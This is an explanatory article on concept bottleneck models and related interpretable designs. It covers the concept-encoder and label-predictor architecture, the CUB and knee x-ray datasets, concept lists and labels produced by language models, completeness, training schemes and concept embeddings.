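# Concept bottleneck models and other built-in interpretable components in vision and language models

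## What a concept bottleneck is

A concept bottleneck model is a neural network that reaches its answer in two steps. It first estimates whether each concept on a fixed list is present in the input. A concept is a named property, such as a bone spur in a knee x-ray or a striped chest on a bird. The model then computes the answer from those estimates alone. An ordinary image classifier turns pixels into a diagnosis or a species through many layers of arithmetic, and the intermediate numbers have no agreed meaning, so a radiologist who disagrees with the result cannot find where the network's calculation departs from her own reasoning.

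In their survey *What's in the Bottle?*, Knab, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) counted two papers on concept bottleneck models from 2020 and 50 from 2025. Most of this work is on image classification, but researchers have also put concept layers into text classifiers and into models that generate images or text.

### The two parts

The standard notation comes from *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020). A concept encoder, g, takes an input x and returns k numbers, one for each concept. A label predictor, f, takes those k numbers and returns the final answer, so the full prediction is f(g(x)). The layer that holds the k numbers is called the concept layer, or bottleneck, and is much smaller than the input. For the knee x-ray task, Koh and colleagues scaled each image to 512 by 512 pixels, about 262,000 numbers, and used a concept layer with ten units.

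A concept bottleneck model has two accuracies. Task accuracy is how often f(g(x)) gives the right answer, and concept accuracy is how often g(x) gives the right concept values. The two can differ, since a model may name the correct species while misjudging the colour of the wing. Koh and colleagues treat concept accuracy as a precondition for everything else, because there is little point in reading or changing a unit labelled "bone spur" if it does not track bone spurs.

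The restriction to "nothing else" separates a bottleneck from two similar designs. In the first, one branch of the network outputs concepts and another outputs the answer. The user sees the same list of concepts, but changing an entry has no effect on the answer because no path leads from the concepts to the answer. In the second, the label predictor receives both the concepts and the raw input. Changing a concept then alters the answer, but the direct path from the input (a side channel) may carry information about the same concept, and the user cannot change that concept in isolation.

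Engineers usually build the encoder from a backbone, a large network already trained on another, bigger task. The backbone converts the image into a hidden state, a vector of perhaps a thousand numbers that summarises the image but whose entries have no names. A linear layer with k outputs then converts the hidden state into k raw scores, called logits, one per concept. It computes each logit by multiplying every entry of the hidden state by a weight, then adding up the products and a constant. A logit z can take any value, and the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), converts it into a probability between 0 and 1. For example, a logit of 0 becomes 0.5, and a logit of 2.2 becomes 0.9.

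Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, built a very small model that distinguishes two species of sparrow. A backbone with fixed weights produces the hidden state, and six small classifiers each use it to predict one concept, such as whether the bird has a striped chest, a white throat or a crested head. The label predictor is a logistic regression (a linear layer followed by the logistic function). In their illustration, the encoder misses the striped chest and the model predicts the wrong species. A user switches "striped chest" on, and the label predictor runs again on the corrected list and predicts the right species. Replacing a predicted concept value and recomputing the answer is called an intervention.

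### A worked example

Suppose a model for knee x-rays has three concepts and a linear label predictor. For one patient, the encoder returns scores of 0.9 for a narrow joint space, 0.2 for a bone spur and 0.4 for calcification. The label predictor multiplies each score by a fixed weight, then adds the products and a constant of −2.0. These numbers are invented.

| Concept | Value from g | Weight in f | Contribution |
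|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow joint space | 0.9 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| Bone spur | 0.2 | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| Calcification | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Constant | | | −2.0 |
| Score for severe arthritis | | | 0.3 |

The score of 0.3 is a logit, which the logistic function converts to a probability of about 0.57. The model therefore predicts that severe arthritis is only slightly more likely than not.

The column of contributions shows why. The diagnosis depends mostly on the joint space, which supplies 1.8 of the 2.3 points in its favor. Without it, the score would be −1.5 and the probability about 0.18. Calcification matters little, since setting it to zero lowers the probability only from 0.57 to 0.52. The bone spur has a high weight, but it contributes little to this patient's score because the encoder found little sign of one. If a radiologist sees a clear spur on the film, she can set the value to 1.0, which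 raises the score to 1.5 and the probability to about 0.82, so this disagreement with the model is worth a second look.

These terms are the computation itself, so nobody has to estimate afterwards how much each concept counted, as one must with a network that has no concept layer. That exactness depends on a linear label predictor. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes the linear form as the original one, but in the original work Koh and colleagues used a linear layer for the bird task and a small three-layer network for the knee task. With the small network, a user can still change a concept and see how the answer changes, but no concept has a fixed weight to read off.

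### Where the idea came from

The two-step design predates the term "concept bottleneck". In *Attribute and Simile Classifiers for Face Verification*, Kumar, Berg and colleagues (2009) used it to decide whether two photographs show the same person. They trained 65 classifiers for describable traits such as gender, eyeglasses, hair colour and nose shape, and ran them on each photograph to get a vector of 65 scores. A final classifier compared the two vectors without using the pixels. The method's error rate on a standard benchmark was about 24 per cent lower than the best earlier result. Online workers supplied more than 125,000 labels in a month for under $5,000.

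Kumar and colleagues also found that many cues to a person's identity have no concise description, so they added a second set of classifiers that scored how closely part of a face resembled the same part of a reference person's face. Combining both sets reduced errors by about 32 per cent, more than either set did alone. Later designers have also had to deal with useful information that named concepts leave out.

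In the same year, Lampert, Nickisch and Harmeling (2009), in *Learning to Detect Unseen Object Classes by Between-Class Attribute Transfer*, used attributes to recognise kinds of animal for which they had no training pictures. A system that has learned to detect stripes and hooves from other animals can recognise a zebra from a written description. They tested this on more than 30,000 images of 50 kinds of animal, described by 85 attributes. Both papers used concepts to improve accuracy or extend recognition to new classes, and explanation was at most a by-product.

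Networks that learned directly from pixels to answer soon overtook these systems in accuracy, which gave the impression that using readable concepts makes a model less accurate. Koh and colleagues revived the design in 2020 with modern networks, gave it its current name, and reported accuracy close to that of ordinary networks on two tasks. They also put a new emphasis on letting people work with the model. A person could ask what it would predict if the x-ray showed no bone spur, or correct a concept it had got wrong. The main practical obstacle was that someone had to label every training image with every concept. *CHOQOLATE* (2026), a recent proposal for organising concept layers, credits models trained on pairs of images and text with removing that obstacle, since they can score how well an image matches the name of a concept.

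### The two standard datasets

Much of the evidence on concept bottlenecks comes from the two datasets that Koh and colleagues chose, and quirks in both affect how to interpret the results.

The first, usually called CUB, contains 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. Wah, Branson and colleagues (2011), in *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*, gathered the images from Flickr, took 312 yes-or-no attributes from an online tool for identifying birds, and paid online workers to mark them in the images. The attributes fall into 28 groups, such as belly colour, which has 15 options.

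Koh and colleagues found these labels noisy because each came from a single worker without expert training, and workers differed on, for example, whether a belly was red or reddish-brown. They therefore took a majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crows in the data were labeled as having black wings, they gave every crow that label. They then kept only the attributes present in at least ten species, which left the 112 concepts that many later papers use. The vote removes noise, but it also gives every bird of a species the same 112 labels, whatever its age or sex and whichever parts the photograph shows. An encoder's prediction of belly color can therefore be scored as correct even when the belly is hidden, if something else in the picture is enough to identify the species.

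Caltech warns on the dataset's page that some of the photographs also appear in ImageNet, a large image collection used to pretrain many backbones, so a backbone may already have been trained on images from the test set. The network that Koh and colleagues used for birds was pretrained on ImageNet.

The second dataset comes from the Osteoarthritis Initiative (OAI), a long-running study of knee osteoarthritis. *Osteoarthritis Initiative*, from the US government's arthritis institute (NIAMS), describes a cohort of 4,796 people who were aged 45 to 79 when they joined and returned over several years for examinations and imaging. Koh and colleagues used 36,369 observations from 4,172 of these people, where one observation is one knee at one visit. The task is to predict the Kellgren-Lawrence grade, the usual measure of arthritis severity on an x-ray.

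Radiologists had also graded 18 more specific findings for these knees. Koh and colleagues dropped the eight that were absent from at least 95 per cent of the training data and kept ten: bone spurs and sclerosis (hardening of the bone) at four sites each, and narrowing of the joint space on the inner and outer sides. Their main text mentions calcification as a concept, but this filter removed it. Radiologists had not assessed most of the findings in people who never showed clear signs of arthritis, and the researchers entered zeros for them, so some of the concept data is assumed. Because of these missing assessments, the findings could not be used to distinguish the two lowest grades, so the researchers merged them.

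Unlike the bird labels, the OAI labels vary from image to image within a grade. They are also unusually closely tied to the grade, since radiologists use the same findings to assign it. This makes OAI a favourable case for concept bottleneck models. Few tasks have a short list of concepts that a profession has already agreed on and that nearly determines the outcome.

### What the design offers, and where it stops

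A person can read a working concept layer, as in the knee example, or correct it and get a new answer without retraining anything. She can also use it to find the source of a mistake. Knab and colleagues give the case of a model that labels a living room as a bedroom. Either the encoder has detected a bed that is not there, or the label predictor has predicted the wrong room from a correct list of concepts, and the two errors need different repairs. In a model that generates images or text, she can also change the concept values to control the output, which is called steering. For example, raising the value for "bright" produces a brighter room.

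All of this concerns the step from concepts to answer, while the step from pixels to concepts remains an ordinary opaque network. Xie, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Fine-Grained Visual-Concept Relations by Disentangled Optimal Transport Concept Bottleneck Models*, note that the readable part is mainly the linear map from concepts to classes. When they traced concept predictions back to regions of the image, they often found the wrong region. For example, a concept for one part of a bird was traced to the background or to a different part of the body. In the knee example, the table does not show whether the 0.9 for a narrow joint space came from the joint or from some other feature of the film that tends to accompany narrow joints in the training data. High concept accuracy does not rule out the second possibility, as Koh and colleagues acknowledge, because the test images may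 share the same accidental pattern.

The design also assumes that the concepts capture everything in the input that is relevant to the answer. When the list of concepts is incomplete, the model loses accuracy, or the missing information passes through the concept values. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, point out that training a unit to predict a concept does not stop it from carrying other information, a problem known as leakage.

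An intervention does not show what would happen to a patient, because it changes a number inside the model and not the knee itself. Koh and colleagues use swelling as an example. If swelling closely accompanies arthritis but does not cause it, a model can use swelling as evidence, and correcting a wrong value for it can improve the prediction, but inducing or relieving the swelling would not change the arthritis. De Felice, Casanova Flores and colleagues (2025), in *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models*, describe a case where this confusion could do harm. A model that predicts lung cancer from "smoker" and "cough" treats both as the same kind of input, so a careless reader might conclude that suppressing the cough lowers the risk. They propose arranging the concepts in a graph of causes and effects, which requires knowing or estimating what causes what. The standard design has no such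 graph, and its weights reflect only which concepts went with which answers in the training data.

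## Choosing the concepts and labelling the data

Before training a concept layer, designers have to decide which concepts to include and how to label the examples. For a narrow medical task, experts can supply both the list and the labels. For a classifier that covers hundreds of kinds of object, designers often get the list from a language model and the labels from a model trained on images and text. A general-purpose language model may need tens of thousands of concepts, far too many for a team to list and label by hand.

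### Lists and labels from people

Radiologists graded each knee X-ray individually, so the knee labels are instance-level. The 112 bird labels are class-level, because every photograph gets the labels chosen for its species by majority vote.

Class-level labels take far less work. A table of 200 species by 112 concepts has 22,400 entries, while judging all 11,788 photographs separately would take about 1.3 million decisions. Class-level labels also suit Lampert and colleagues' task of recognising an animal from a written description, since the description covers the species, not a particular photograph.

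A label given to a whole species can be wrong for a single photograph. Suppose that a species has a striped breast and a photograph shows the bird from behind. The stripes are hidden, but the training label for "striped breast" is still 1, so training penalises the encoder for returning a low value. The encoder can avoid the penalty by identifying the species from its back or wings and returning the value that goes with that species. The "striped breast" unit then partly detects species, and because the test labels have the same fault, these predictions are scored as correct. Correcting concepts by hand also becomes unreliable. A user who sees no stripes and switches the concept off moves the concept values away from the pattern that the label predictor learned for the species, which can make a correct prediction wrong.

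Instance-level labels avoid this fault but bring back the disagreements between workers that the vote removed. How much people disagree depends partly on the concepts. Bogani and colleagues, who built one model for birds and another for fraudulent emails, considered the bird concepts more objective. People agree more easily on whether a bird has a white throat than on whether an email puts its reader under "time pressure". The researchers also limited each model to six concepts, three indicating each class, to reduce the mental load on its users.

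### Lists written by a language model

When no expert list exists, a language model can propose one. Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues (2022) built LaBo, a system that does this for any set of classes, in *Language in a Bottle*. They prompted GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, to describe what each class looks like and collected 500 sentences per class. A smaller language model split these into short phrases, such as "brown head with white stripes", and a text search removed the class names. Ambiguous class names needed special prompts. For example, GPT-3 at first described birds when prompted about the flower called bird of paradise.

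For 200 bird species this produces 100,000 sentences, so the method depends heavily on selection. LaBo chooses the same number of phrases for each class. From the candidates S for a class, it looks for the set C that maximises

F(C) = α · Σ D(c) + β · Σ max φ(c₁, c₂)

The first sum runs over the chosen phrases c, and D(c) measures how sharply a phrase separates the classes. The second sum adds up, for each candidate c₁ in S, its similarity φ to the closest chosen phrase c₂. The constants α and β weight the two sums.

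LaBo calculates D with CLIP, an OpenAI model that converts images and texts into vectors in a shared space, where a picture and a fitting caption lie close together. For each class, LaBo averages the match between a phrase and the training images, then scales the averages so that they add up to 1 across classes. D(c) is the sum of p log p over the classes, where p is a class's scaled average. This is the negative of the entropy. A phrase that matched all 200 species equally would score −log 200, or about −5.3. A phrase that matched only four species, all equally, would score about −1.4, and one that matched a single species would score 0, the maximum.

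The second sum keeps LaBo from choosing several phrases that all mean "striped wings". Once one such phrase is in the set, another adds almost nothing to the total, because the candidates near it already have a close match. These diminishing returns also make the search manageable, because repeatedly adding the phrase that raises the total most produces a set whose total is provably within a constant factor of the best possible. LaBo then uses CLIP's match between a phrase and an image as the concept value, so nobody has to label images with concepts.

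Yang and colleagues tested LaBo on 11 image datasets against a linear classifier that used CLIP's image vectors without concepts. With one training image per class, LaBo averaged 63.4 per cent accuracy and the linear classifier 51.7. The two were equal at four images per class, and LaBo scored slightly lower with all the training data, at 85.7 per cent against 87.4. GPT-3's descriptions evidently help most when there are few training images. Human evaluators found the phrases largely understandable, visual and factual.

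The selection doesn't check whether a phrase is true of a given image, though. D is higher for phrases that CLIP associates with fewer classes, so the ideal phrase fits only one species and is close to being another name for it. Similarity scores are also harder to interpret than labels. Feng, Kothari and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Concept Bottleneck Models with LLM Priors*, give the example of a bird with no grey breast. A person asked about a grey breast would answer 0, but a model that uses soft scores might return 0.2 because the bird has a blue breast or a grey head.

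### How machine labels compare with expert labels

*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Barbiero and colleagues, 2026) measured how well machine labels agree with human ones. The labelling models were given the existing human-made concept lists, so any difference came from the labels and not the choice of concepts. CLIP returned similarity scores. Grounding DINO, which locates objects that fit a text description, and LLaVA, which answers questions about images, returned yes-or-no labels. The study used CUB, CelebA (celebrity portraits with 39 concepts such as hair colour) and Shapes3d (computer-drawn objects with 42 concepts for properties such as shape and colour).

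The first number in each cell of the table is precision, the share of the machine's labels that matched the human labels. The second is recall, the share of the human labels that the machine also assigned. Both are averages over all concepts.

| Labelling model | Shapes3d | CelebA | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.32 / 0.30 | 0.58 / 0.65 | 0.53 / 0.58 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.18 / 0.64 | 0.56 / 0.54 | 0.97 / 0.90 |
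| LLaVA | 0.13 / 0.13 | 0.69 / 0.67 | 0.92 / 0.66 |

The worst results came from the simplest pictures. The models have almost certainly learned colours and shapes, so Debole and colleagues suspect that the drawn scenes differ too much from the training images. The high scores on CUB call for some caution, because the usual 112 labels describe the species and can mark a part as present even when it is hidden in the photo. All three labelling models were fairly small. The researchers left out larger ones because they are expensive to run over a whole dataset, but accept that larger models might label better.

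Poor concept labels are easy to miss because task accuracy can stay high. A follow-up paper, *Concepts Worth Having* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2026), scored models by F1, which combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1. On CelebA, where the task is to predict a person's gender, a model trained to match CLIP's scores reached 0.99 on the task but only 0.58 on the concepts, while one trained on all the human labels reached 0.96 and 0.77. On CUB, the model trained to match CLIP scored 0.67 on the task and 0.48 on the concepts, while the one trained on human labels scored 0.69 and 0.86.

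### Adding a few hundred human labels

The follow-up also tests a compromise. It assumes that CLIP places similar images close together, even though it often fails to match an image to the right words, so a few human labels can be extended to similar images. The researchers revealed the human labels for only 340 training images, 40 at the start and 60 more in each of five rounds. They fitted a Gaussian process to these labels, a statistical method that predicts a value for a new point from nearby labelled points, with more uncertainty the further away they are. The influence of a labelled image at distance d is proportional to exp(−d²/2ρ²), where ρ is a length learned from the data. The influence falls to 61 per cent of its maximum at distance ρ and to about 1 per cent at 3ρ. Each round added labels for the concepts with the greatest uncertainty.

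The table gives F1 scores for the concepts. The fourth dataset has about 10,000 images of skin lesions, and its concepts are seven types of lesion.

| Dataset | Best model with machine labels only | Standard model, 340 images | Gaussian process on CLIP, 340 images | Standard model, all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3d | 0.57 | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| CelebA | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Skin lesions | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
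| CUB | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.86 |

The machine-labelled models did especially badly on skin lesions, scoring between 0.50 and 0.57 on a measure where guessing scores 0.50. With 340 human labels, the Gaussian process matched a model that had all the human labels. The Gaussian process may not be essential, since a plain linear classifier with the same 340 images did about as well in two of the eight combinations of dataset and backbone. Most of the gain seems to come from combining a good backbone with some reliable labels.

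An earlier study supports the same conclusion. *Improving Concept Alignment in Vision-Language Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) used a few labelled examples per class to correct CLIP's scores. It reports that concept accuracy rose by 39.1 per cent on CUB and 32.1 per cent on AwA2, a dataset of animals, while task accuracy rose by only 5.6 and 3.1 per cent.

Machine labelling can also use more careful methods than a single similarity score. In *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026), a model receives a grid of 25 images and marks which ones show a named concept. The images come from a balanced mix of classes so that the concept does not become tied to one class. This produces instance-level labels without human work, but only for part of the dataset.

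### Tens of thousands of concepts for text

A concept list for a language model has to cover almost anything people write about. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Guide Labs, August 2026) describes a pipeline called Atlas that builds such a list and labels a training corpus with it. The company had found existing lists inadequate. One had 40,000 entries, but they were all single words, which cannot express an idea such as "gradient clipping for recurrent networks". Others covered only narrow tasks such as sorting news stories.

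Guide Labs began with 6.6 million documents, including web pages, academic writing, mathematics, code, and questions and answers. Software divided them into 44 million chunks, joining sentences until a chunk reached about 150 tokens (words or pieces of words), or 256 for mathematics and code. Mistral-Small, an open-weight language model, then wrote 10 to 15 tags for each chunk, describing its topic, purpose, tone and other features. For a passage about characters in a Pokémon cartoon going fishing, the tags included "anime", "storytelling" and "lighthearted". This produced about 500 million tags, of which 14 million were distinct. Guide Labs accepted duplicates because later steps could merge them but could not recover ideas that the tags had missed.

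The next step turned tags into concepts. An embedding model converted each distinct tag into a vector, and a clustering algorithm sorted the vectors into 80,000 groups, so that "missing pet" and "missing dog" would ideally end up together. Mistral-Small rated how coherent each group was, and Guide Labs discarded about 17,000 that scored too low. Mistral-Small then gave each remaining group a short name and a one-sentence description. Several rounds of merging near-duplicates left just over 33,000 concepts. Science accounts for 38 per cent of them, which reflects the mixture of documents.

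The whole training corpus contains about 11 billion chunks, or 1.5 trillion tokens. To label it, Guide Labs trained a much smaller model, called the annotator, on 2.3 million of the tagged chunks, chosen to include enough examples of rare concepts. These chunks have only positive labels, and the tagging may have missed some concepts, so the training treats unmarked concepts as unknown rather than absent. The annotator's labels apply to a whole chunk and do not show which words express the concept.

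A language model judge rated how relevant each label was to its chunk, from 1 to 5. The original tags averaged 3.62 and the concepts 3.50, but the annotator's predictions on new chunks, which are the labels a model trains on, averaged only 2.94. These averages are more informative than the reported success rates of 95 per cent and above, because Guide Labs counts a rating of 2 as a success although its instructions to the judge define 2 as "weakly present". The judge was also the model that had written the tags, but on small samples people gave ratings about 0.4 points higher than it did, which is some evidence against a bias in its own favour.

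### Do people recognise the concepts?

A language model can give a plausible name to a group of tags that have little in common, so Guide Labs also ran a study with people. The study used "lifted words", which are unusually frequent in the chunks that carry a given concept. The lift of a word w for a concept c is P(w | c) / P(w). For example, if "trawler" made up 0.2 per cent of the words in chunks about fishing and 0.001 per cent of all words, its lift would be 200.

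In the first phase, nine people read the lifted words for 100 concepts without seeing the concepts' names. They wrote their own name for each list and rated from 1 to 5 whether the words formed a recognisable concept. The average rating was 3.52. Of the 303 responses, 55 per cent were 4 or 5, and 17 per cent were 1 or 2.

In the second phase, eight people rated how well different names fitted the lifted words for 34 concepts, without knowing where the names came from. Atlas names averaged 3.98, and names that people wrote in the first phase averaged 3.50. Names borrowed from other concepts scored lower, averaging 2.72 for concepts with similar names and 2.08 for neighbours in a library classification. Atlas names beat human ones in about 62 per cent of direct comparisons.

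This is decent evidence that the names describe real patterns, though the study covered only 34 of the 33,000 concepts, and a noticeable minority of word lists made little sense to people. The study does not test whether the annotator attaches concepts to the right chunks. The main evidence for that is the average rating of 2.94.

### Completeness

A list of concepts can have perfect labels and still omit something needed for the task. The list is complete if the input provides no further information about the answer once the concept values are known. This means that the conditional mutual information I(Y; X | C) is zero or close to it, where X is the input, C the concept values and Y the answer. This quantity equals H(Y | C) − H(Y | X, C), which is the uncertainty about the answer given only the concept values, minus the uncertainty given both the concept values and the input.

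Suppose two equally common species share every concept on the list and differ only in bill length, which the photograph shows. The concepts leave one bit of uncertainty about which of the two species it is, and the photograph leaves none. I(Y; X | C) is then one bit, and a label predictor that receives only the true concept values cannot exceed 50 per cent accuracy on these two species. Adding "long bill" to the list reduces I(Y; X | C) to zero. A list can be complete even when the photograph doesn't settle the species, because the remaining uncertainty appears in both terms and cancels out.

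Class-level labels make a concept list look more complete than it is. If every species has a different set of 112 values, the labels identify the species, so I(Y; X | C) is zero even for a photograph that shows hardly any of the bird. If the same concepts were labelled only where they are visible, several species might well remain possible.

Real concept lists are incomplete for several reasons. Feng and colleagues point out that the number of possible concepts has no limit. To predict whether a patient will return to hospital, a designer might list "smoking status", but whether the patient has quit, or uses other substances, could matter more. Some useful cues have no short name, as Kumar and colleagues found with faces. Designers also remove concepts because rare ones have too few examples to learn from and long lists are hard to read. Named concepts leave out even more in text. Knowing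 that a passage is a light-hearted story about fishing is not enough to determine its next word, so *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* adds unlabelled units to capture the rest.

A longer concept list usually raises task accuracy, but higher accuracy is only weak evidence that the list is complete. Debole and colleagues tested three machine-labelled methods on CUB and got lower task accuracy than the original papers reported. They attribute the difference to using the standard 112 concepts instead of lists of up to ten thousand phrases. They also cite earlier findings that a larger concept layer can raise accuracy even when its concepts are meaningless. Leakage can also let a model match an ordinary network's accuracy without a complete list.

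Another option is to revise the list during training. BC-LLM, developed by Feng and colleagues, keeps a short list, often of about five concepts. It drops one concept and prompts a language model with information from part of the data to suggest replacements. It then compares how well the old and new lists predict the rest of the data. In the basic version, it always accepts a replacement that predicts better and sometimes accepts a worse one, with a probability equal to the ratio of the new list's likelihood to the old one's. Accepting some worse lists helps the search avoid getting stuck on a mediocre one. Feng and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, the search converges on the best list of the chosen length as the data grow, even if the language model's suggestions are poor. That list may still leave out relevant concepts.

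### Matching the approach to the task

Expert-written concept lists with instance-level labels suit tasks like grading knee X-rays, where specialists already share a short vocabulary and mistakes are serious enough to justify the cost of labelling. Class-level labels are adequate for describing classes, but they are a poor basis for telling a user what is in a particular image.

A language model's list of concepts is a reasonable start for everyday photographs without concept labels, especially when there are few training images. If people will rely on the concepts as explanations, it is worth paying for human labels on a few hundred examples. Labelling 340 bird photographs with all 112 concepts takes about 38,000 decisions, roughly 3 per cent of the number needed for the whole dataset. Specialist images such as skin lesions need human labels most, because the machine labels for them were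 close to guesses. When even experts are unsure which factors matter, as with hospital readmission, a method that revises its list of concepts has an advantage over one that fixes the list in advance.

Labelling general text at the scale of Atlas has to be automatic. People can still check samples of the labels, especially for rare concepts and any concepts they plan to use to control the model.

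## Building and training the concept layer in an image model

Almost any image classifier can become a concept bottleneck model once its training images have concept labels. Koh and colleagues resized one layer of an existing network to k units, one per concept, and added a loss that penalises each unit for differing from its label. The designer must also choose how to train the concept encoder g and the label predictor f, and what kind of value each unit passes from g to f. If retraining the network takes too much compute, or the images have no concept labels, the designer can add the concept layer to a pretrained backbone.

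### Three training schemes

Training changes a model's weights to reduce a loss, a number that grows as the predictions get worse. The loss L_Y measures the error in the final answer, and L_C measures the error in a single concept. Each training image xᵢ has a correct answer yᵢ and a list of concept labels cᵢ, whose j-th entry is cᵢⱼ.

Independent training treats the two parts as separate problems. The encoder learns to predict the labels from the image, and the label predictor learns to get the answer from the true labels:

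g minimises Σᵢ Σⱼ L_C(gⱼ(xᵢ), cᵢⱼ), and f minimises Σᵢ L_Y(f(cᵢ), yᵢ)

Sequential training produces the same encoder, but the label predictor then learns from the encoder's output, errors included:

f minimises Σᵢ L_Y(f(g(xᵢ)), yᵢ)

Joint training changes both parts at once:

f and g minimise Σᵢ [ L_Y(f(g(xᵢ)), yᵢ) + λ Σⱼ L_C(gⱼ(xᵢ), cᵢⱼ) ]

The weight λ sets how much concept errors count in the combined loss. If a change to the encoder would lower the task loss by 0.05 but raise the total concept loss by 0.3, then with λ = 1 the combined loss would rise by 0.25, so training avoids the change. With λ = 0.01 it would fall by 0.047, so training makes the change. At λ = 0 the concept labels have no influence and the result is an ordinary network, while a very large λ comes close to sequential training. Koh and colleagues chose the value with the best task accuracy among those that kept concept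 accuracy high, which was 1 for knees and 0.01 for birds.

Their 2020 results are below. The x-ray column gives the root mean square error (RMSE) on a severity scale from 0 to 3, so a value of 0.42 means predictions were typically off by a little under half a grade.

| Model | Bird species error | Bird concept error | X-ray RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 24.0% | 3.4% | 0.435 |
| Sequential | 24.3% | 3.4% | 0.418 |
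| Joint | 19.9% | 3.1% | 0.418 |
| Unrestricted | 17.5% | – | 0.441 |
| Unrestricted, concepts as an extra training target | 16.2% | – | 0.425 |

On x-rays the bottleneck did not hurt performance. On birds it lowered accuracy by about 6.5 percentage points with independent training and 2.4 with joint training, compared with the plain unrestricted network. The network in the last row also learned to predict the concepts, but its answer did not have to pass through them. It was more accurate than the plain network, so concept labels evidently improve accuracy by themselves. The joint bottleneck, trained with the same labels, was 3.7 points less accurate than this network.

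Independent training suits models whose concept predictions people will correct. Its label predictor learned from true concept values, so it had the lowest x-ray error when true values replaced all the predictions. Without corrections, it did slightly worse than the other methods. Sequential training lets the label predictor adjust to the encoder's typical errors. If the encoder often misses bone spurs, the predictor can rely more on the joint space. But Knab and colleagues point out that a user doesn't know what values the encoder typically produces, so a correction can have odd effects.

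In joint training, errors in the answer also change the encoder, which improves accuracy but encourages leakage. None of the three schemes has become standard.

A bottleneck can also reduce the number of images a model needs. With about a quarter of the x-ray data, Koh and colleagues' sequential model did as well as the unrestricted network with all of it. They offer a partial explanation for a simple case, in which the image is a list of d numbers and both the k concepts and the answer are linear functions of it plus random noise. As the training set grows, the error that an independent bottleneck could still remove, divided by the same quantity for a direct model, is at most

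((k/d)·σ_Y² + σ_C²) / (σ_Y² + σ_C²)

where σ_Y² and σ_C² are the amounts of noise in the answers and in the concept labels. With 10 concepts, 1,000 inputs, σ_Y² = 1 and σ_C² = 0.1, the ratio is 0.1. If the concept labels are as noisy as the answers, it rises to about 0.5. A short list of reliably labelled concepts therefore helps most, and knee x-rays come close to that.

### What a concept unit holds

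The strictest choice is a yes/no value. The encoder computes a probability and passes on 1 if it is at least 0.5 and 0 otherwise. This leaves little room for leakage, but it also discards the difference between 0.51 and 0.99. In *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, Park (2026) found that this lowered accuracy slightly, from 67.5 per cent with probabilities to 67.3 per cent with yes/no values on CUB, and from 39.3 to 38.0 per cent on CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures of 100 kinds of object.

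Yes/no units also make joint training harder. A threshold is flat on both sides of its step, so a small change in the encoder's weights doesn't change the answer, and training gets no signal about which way to move them. Designers usually work around this by passing on a yes/no value but computing the weight changes as if a smooth function had produced it. Independent training avoids the problem because no signal has to travel from f back to g.

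A probability preserves the encoder's uncertainty, but its exact value can also carry other information. For example, an encoder could return 0.91 for one species' white throat and 0.94 for another's, and the label predictor could learn to tell the species apart by that difference.

Koh and colleagues mostly used logits for the bird images because logits gave better accuracy. Their joint model had an error of 19.9 per cent with logits and 22.4 per cent with probabilities. They suspect that the logistic function makes training harder. Its slope is 0.25 at a logit of 0 but only about 0.007 at a logit of 5, so the gradient from the error in the final answer almost vanishes for concepts predicted with confidence. However, no logit value obviously means "present". Koh and colleagues therefore switched a concept on by setting its logit to the 95th percentile of its values on the training images,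 and switched it off by using the 5th percentile.

A single number is also ambiguous when it is low. Knab and colleagues note that a value near zero can mean weak evidence for a concept, evidence against it, or that its status is unknown. For example, the "white belly" unit still outputs a value when a photograph doesn't show the bird's belly.

### Concept embeddings

A unit can also hold a vector, which gives each concept more capacity. Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Embedding Models*, had the encoder compute two vectors for each concept, c⁺ for its presence and c⁻ for its absence. A small scoring function, shared by all the concepts, takes both vectors and returns the probability p that the concept is present. The unit then passes on a mixture:

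c = p·c⁺ + (1 − p)·c⁻

As an example with invented numbers, if c⁺ is (2, 0), c⁻ is (0, 1) and p is 0.1, the label predictor receives (0.2, 0.9). If a user says that the concept is present, p becomes 1 and the predictor receives (2, 0). To make the predictor respond to such changes, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues used a method they call RandInt, which replaces each p with the true label a quarter of the time during joint training.

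The vectors help most when a single number per concept is not enough. One artificial task has two concepts, and the answer is yes when exactly one is present. A linear label predictor with weights w₁ and w₂ and constant b cannot solve this from two yes/no values. It would need b < 0, w₁ + b > 0 and w₂ + b > 0, but these imply w₁ + w₂ + b > 0, which gives the wrong answer when both concepts are present. Concept embeddings did much better on this task. They also raised accuracy by up to 45 percentage points on another artificial task, where the concept list was incomplete. On a version of CelebA with six concepts, they beat a network without concepts by about 5 points.

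The gain comes from at least one of the two vectors carrying information about the other vector's concept. A linear predictor adds up one contribution from each vector, so if each vector depended only on its own concept, the sum would lead to the same contradiction.

In the bird experiments, the vectors for "has white wings" similarly separated birds with white wings from birds without them, but within each group the birds also clustered by species. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues take this as a sign that the vectors capture richer meaning. It is also leakage in the usual sense, since species is not part of what "white wings" means, and it makes the model harder to interpret, because two birds with identical concept probabilities can have different vectors and get different answers.

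### Concepts that depend on one another

The designs so far predict each concept separately from the image. If a user corrects "yellow primary colour" on a photograph of a yellow warbler, the probability of a yellow crown does not change, although yellow birds tend to have yellow crowns. The user has to correct the related concepts one at a time.

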